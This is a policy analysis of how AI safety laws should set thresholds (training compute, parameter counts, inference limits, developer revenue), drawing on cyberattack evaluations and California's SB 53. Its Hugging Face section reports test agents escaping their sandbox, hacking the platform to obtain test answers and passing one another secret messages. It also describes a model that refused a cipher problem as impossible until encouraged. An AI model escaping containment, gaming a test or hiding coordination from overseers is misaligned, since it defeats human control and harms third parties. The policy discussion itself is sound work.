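Researchers also express the effect of the budget as a change in time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which uses an 80% success rate, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million extended one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In a separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon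 rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

However, a bigger token budget does not turn a weak model into a strong one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens. With the same budget, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. If twenty times the tokens extended Sonnet 4.5's horizon sixfold, as it did for the model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, it would reach only about an hour and a half. The increase would probably be smaller, because McFadyen and colleagues found that older models usually gain less from additional tokens. On "The Last Ones", Sonnet 4.5 stopped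 making progress well before its budget ran out.

The computation involved is small compared with that used in training. By the usual formula, processing 100 million tokens with Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the EU's lowest threshold for training compute. AISI estimated that a run of that length cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

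### Where Mythos's ability came from

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI similarly suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in the same three areas, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026).

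This counts against the idea that hacking depends mainly on specialized facts, although ordinary training text almost certainly taught Mythos a good deal about security. It helps less in choosing between the views, because general skills could come from more training compute, more active parameters or better post-training, and Anthropic has disclosed none of these for Mythos.

A later version of Mythos Preview provides weak evidence that training methods affect cyberattack capability. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which the earlier version had never completed. The first improvement could easily be chance, but the second is harder to dismiss. Both versions presumably have the same number of parameters, so the difference would have to come from further training. There is a similar pattern in open models.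 Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% with the same harness. If Z.ai changed the training but not the model's size, as is usual for this kind of update, parameter count would not have predicted the 25.5-point gain.

### HAWK and the cost of a discovery

HAWK is an experimental digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its stated sender, designed to resist future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Mythos Preview found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody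 had deployed HAWK, so no data was at risk.

Memorized knowledge doesn't seem to have been the bottleneck, since Mythos had access to published papers and began with a long review of them. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model contributed a long search through possible combinations, with experiments to test them. Several copies of Mythos worked in parallel, and one of them rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. A single short attempt could easily have ended with that rejection. The human operator, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly helped organize the project.

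The spending was more than a thousand times the cost of one of AISI's runs with Opus 4.6, though Mythos also costs more per token. Anthropic's second result also cost about $100,000. Mythos wrote about a billion tokens while improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. At first it wouldn't attempt the problem because it considered progress impossible, so the large budget was of little use until a researcher sent it a few encouraging messages.

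Inference spending helped produce the HAWK result, which a short test would have missed, but we can't tell how much the spending contributed because Anthropic has not reported giving an older or smaller model the same 60 hours. Anthropic does say that language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, which suggests that the same spending would have achieved much less then.

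### How to separate the measures

None of these studies varies total parameters, active parameters and training compute independently. The closest existing design comes from outside cybersecurity. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* sorted models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on each test. On a test of reasoning about long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The same comparison on hacking tasks would show how far longer attempts can compensate for less training. Every model would need to use the same harness, because Provos's results suggest that the harness can matter as much as the choice of model.

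The family of mixture-of-experts models that would settle the question in biology would also settle it for cyberattacks. Researchers would run three kinds of test: asking the models about known software flaws without giving them tools, having them search whole codebases for flaws found after their training ended, and having them attack simulated networks with budgets from 1 million to 100 million tokens.

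- If the second view is right, additional experts should improve recall but barely affect the other two tests. Models with different active parameter counts should perform about equally well on the simulated networks when they use the same total inference compute, which means giving the smaller ones more tokens.
- If training compute is the best predictor, models with equal training compute should do about equally well on all three tests when they have the same token budget.
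- If methods matter most, giving one model several kinds of post-training should change its results more than a realistic change in size does.

Once the models exist, testing them would be much cheaper than in biology, because a computer can score every attempt. About 60 attempts per model are enough to reliably distinguish one that completes a network 10% of the time from one that completes it 30% of the time. At AISI's estimate of $46 per run for GLM-5.2, those attempts would cost less than $3,000 per model.

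## What a safety threshold should measure

Automated hacking tests cost a few thousand dollars per model, but detecting a doubled success rate in a biology trial would take more than 600 participants. No regulator could require both for every new model. A threshold for choosing which models to test therefore needs a measure that is cheap and available early. Deciding which safeguards a model needs requires a measure as close to the harm as possible, even if it takes months to obtain. Parameter count and training compute are candidates only for choosing which models to test.

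### Company safeguards follow capability

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes compute thresholds as at best a first filter for models that may need closer examination (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Company frameworks more often use capability thresholds. Each of these names an ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold would be more direct because it would limit the probability and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour. The Forum considers this too difficult for now, partly because there is little accident data.

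The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all base safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI rates models as "high" or "critical" in areas such as cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind has used "critical capability levels" since 2024. Under Anthropic's framework, one test is whether a model can help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

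People can disagree about what a capability threshold requires. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, without safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's framework requires. OpenAI disputed this.

### When to test again

For several years, companies used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance, so it rises when methods improve as well as when a developer uses more compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's framework of the same year required them after twofold growth, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold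 increase. If methods improve sixfold per year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer that never used more compute would still reach OpenAI's threshold in under five months and Google DeepMind's in a year.

The measure relied on estimates from pretraining trends, which capture little of what post-training adds, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. Outsiders also can't check a company's figure without knowing how well its older methods scaled.

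OpenAI's 2025 revision instead relies on judgment about whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A trigger based on release catches improvements that don't show up in a FLOP count, but it comes too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

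### The Hugging Face incident

That happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. Five days after Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off the usual safety filters and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging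 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that one day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The official appears to have meant the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Arnold and Llerena explain that the law has four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially higher catastrophic risk. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and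 the financial damage was limited. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that the earlier bill would have covered the incident. Both bills set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which also suggests that lowering it alone would probably have changed nothing in this case.

The compute threshold could matter in another case. The fourth category of incident applies only to frontier models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the models involved were below the threshold, even a much broader definition of an incident would not have covered them.

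Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if the events harmed nobody. They also want laws to cover models that companies use only internally. Regular reports would suit such models better than reports tied to a release, and would remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

California is now considering changes. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, Ziosi (2026) writes that California has to choose, among other things, which companies to cover.

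Changing the compute threshold will probably take a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also removed the draft's coverage of models below the compute threshold. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must report each year on whether the thresholds still make sense, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, but the report can only inform a decision to change them.

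### A lower compute threshold

One proposal in the federal debate would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the proposal on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that compliance would cost smaller firms and independent developers relatively more, which would help the large laboratories. He also put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

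Anthropic's disclosure undermines the comparison with leading models, because some of the most capable Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than ten times the proposed amount of compute and fell below the existing American threshold. Other companies may well have used 10²⁷ operations. But a threshold has to be low enough to cover the model that could be dangerous with the least training compute, and the size of the largest training run has little bearing on that.

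The argument about cost depends on who would have to comply. Performing 10²⁵ operations on H100 chips at half their peak speed takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $11 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Few independent developers could spend that on one training run, but a start-up could. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups. A company that only modifies someone else's large model might still be covered, depending on whether the law counts the compute used to train the original.

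Many more models will cross these lines over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their forecasts:

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
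|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These forecasts may be too high because they rely on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have usually been too high for Claude models. But Kumar and Manning used a database that includes only notable models, which biases the forecasts downward.

A regulator could keep the number of models manageable by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. However, this threshold would rise as the largest run grew, while better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the required compute falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the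 fastest of these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²² in two years, which is below the EU's lowest threshold. A relative threshold would therefore exempt more and more models as capable as those the regulator previously tested.

Compute thresholds can take effect before training begins, and a large training run is hard to hide because it requires so many chips. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways, drawn from earlier research, to build a capable model without exceeding the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of trained models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using much more compute for inference. A law could address reuse and expansion by counting the compute used to train every component. But extra inference adds nothing to training compute, so a training threshold can't account for it, no matter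 how low the threshold is set.

### A total-parameter threshold

A developer chooses the total parameter count before training, and anyone can check it later if the weights are public. A threshold of 500 billion parameters, for example, would cover Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. It would miss Llama 3.1 405B and every small model, including those trained on a much stronger model's outputs or on a hazardous subject.

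Critics of a threshold based on total parameters have a good argument. Adding experts to a sparse model barely changes the compute needed for each token, so a developer can multiply the total parameters while using about the same training compute. The extra parameters may help little, or even make a small model worse at mathematics, as Nakamura and colleagues found. A larger model is also not necessarily more dangerous. Kimi K3 is much larger than Beam but did no better on the two tests of work with viruses and other dangerous pathogens.

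But adding parameters takes little extra training compute, which is also the best reason to count them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, storage capacity depended mostly on total parameters. If that holds for large models, a developer can greatly increase a model's storage capacity, and a compute threshold won't detect the change.

This evidence is enough to justify requiring recall tests for models above a certain parameter count. These tests can be run and scored automatically, so testing a harmless model would be little burden on its developer. The evidence isn't enough to justify basing safeguards on size, because it comes from ordinary or invented facts, and no study has shown that models that store more facts give an attacker more help.

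Developers could also manipulate a parameter count by moving facts into a searchable database, which has no parameters, or by building a model just below the threshold. A law would have to specify whether lookup tables such as DeepSeek's Engram count as parameters. The count can also overstate a model's storage capacity, because quantization can remove much of that capacity without changing the number of parameters.

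### Combining compute and parameters

An either-or rule would require tests if a model crossed either threshold. A rule with separate triggers would use each threshold to choose the type of test. A high total parameter count would trigger tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and high training compute would trigger tests of reasoning and hacking. Compute is a sensible trigger for reasoning tests because reasoning seems to need both enough active parameters and enough training text, and the formula for training compute multiplies the two.

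The table applies these rules to four open-weight models, with thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and 500 billion total parameters. Meta made the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, by cutting down a larger Llama model. It then trained the result on up to 9 trillion tokens, partly using the outputs of two larger Llama models.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 | Beam | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 1.04 trillion | 501 billion | 3.2 billion |
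| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 23.8 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute threshold alone | Tests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Parameter threshold alone | Exempt | Tests | Tests | Exempt |
| Either-or rule | Tests | Tests | Tests | Exempt |
| Separate triggers | Reasoning tests only | Knowledge tests only | Knowledge tests only | Exempt |

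The either-or rule, which gives both kinds of test to any model that crosses either threshold, covers all three large models. Separate triggers do worse, despite looking more precise, because they would exempt Kimi K2 from the reasoning tests even though it did much better than Llama 3.1 405B on hard science questions. Until researchers better understand what reasoning depends on, the either-or rule seems safer.

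Beam is close to both thresholds. It exceeds the parameter threshold by only a billion, so its developer, Reflection AI, could have stayed below it by using slightly fewer experts. Whether Beam exceeds the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on its reinforcement learning, which took four weeks on about 10,500 chips and isn't included in the table. The total would exceed the threshold if the chips were equivalent to H100s and averaged more than about 27% of peak speed. Reinforcement learning is often less efficient than pre-training, so Beam could fall on either side, though a law that counted only pre-training compute would exempt it.

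Llama 3.2 3B is far below both thresholds, which is probably right for a model this weak. But a future model with the same parameter count and training compute could learn from a far better teacher model.

### Loss limits and capability indexes

A limit on pretraining loss could catch a model that became more capable through better data or methods without using more compute. Developers can measure loss during training, so a regulator could require tests before post-training starts. However, the limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4o, and from better tools. It would also be open to the manipulation Kaplan describes.

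A regulator would first need a way to compare different companies' models. It could keep a secret collection of texts and measure each model's loss per character on it. It could do this without the developer's help if the developer had released the model's weights from before post-training. Post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text, so a finished chatbot's loss wouldn't be comparable. For closed models, the regulator would need access that doesn't reveal the texts to the company.

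A capability index, which combines many tests into one score, comes closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know. It would catch small distilled models and most improvements in method, including those from post-training. But the final score is available only when the model is nearly finished, which is too late to decide whether training should go ahead. The index could also miss a specialized model, since one trained mostly on pathogen data might do badly on the general questions.

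A developer could also manipulate a test by giving the model few tokens or poor tools to make it look weak, so a rule would have to specify the number of tokens and the tools. The test would still not cover what users build after release, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason not to rely on capability thresholds alone.

Neither loss nor a capability index measures how easily an attacker can misuse a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 2025 tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, indicated that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's models were also below California's compute threshold.

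### Rules based on the developer

A law could instead cover every model from a large developer, as measured by revenue, including small distilled models and models the company uses only internally. A regulator could check the company's revenue at any time from its accounts, and nobody would have to decide whether the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack had crossed a compute threshold.

A threshold based on revenue would miss a laboratory that has plenty of investment but no product, while one based on research spending would cover it. Such a law would still miss small companies and anyone who modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. It would also have to count affiliated companies together, because large companies might try to split off the unit that trains their models.

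California combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million in an earlier draft to $500 million. Because the duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions, a rich company can avoid them by training efficiently enough. Removing or lowering the compute threshold for rich companies alone would close that gap without adding costs for smaller firms. This answers Sacks's objection about cost better than a high compute threshold for everyone does.

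A law that covered every model from a large company would go too far, because these companies also build minor systems, such as tools that transcribe speech. The law could exempt models that score low on a capability index and weren't trained on hazardous biology or hacking. This would shift the burden of proof from the government to companies, which would have to show that a model was weak.

### Limits on inference

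None of the laws with compute thresholds counts inference, the computation a model uses to answer. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code all leave it out. According to Orrick, SB 53's definition also covers only training.

Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. MIRI found, in a test on long documents, that extra tokens can make up for less training. That result may not carry over to hacking, but it suggests that a model trained with less compute than a threshold allows could still reach a dangerous capability by using more tokens.

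An inference limit could cap a customer's computation per task, or require the provider to examine unusually large projects. It might have flagged the attack on HAWK, which used about $100,000 of computing. But each attempt at AISI's simulated takeover of a company network cost at most about $85 with the models AISI priced. A limit low enough to flag such an attempt would also flag much ordinary programming. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts.

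Someone would also have to monitor inference. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor inference, verify it or enforce rules on it, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. These ratings are largely one researcher's, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring queries also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording the size of a training run.

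Cloud companies seem the natural place to apply such rules because they already keep customer records. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply compute, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate only model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Rules for cloud companies would still leave a large gap for open-weight models. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and it may be impossible to prove that every copy has been deleted.

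Barnett concludes that governments that want to prevent catastrophically dangerous models should stop them from being trained, and considers an international agreement to ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods would keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A ban needs a much more accurate measure than a rule that only selects models for testing, because a ban set too low would prevent developers from building harmless models, while a testing threshold set too low would only make them run some unnecessary tests.
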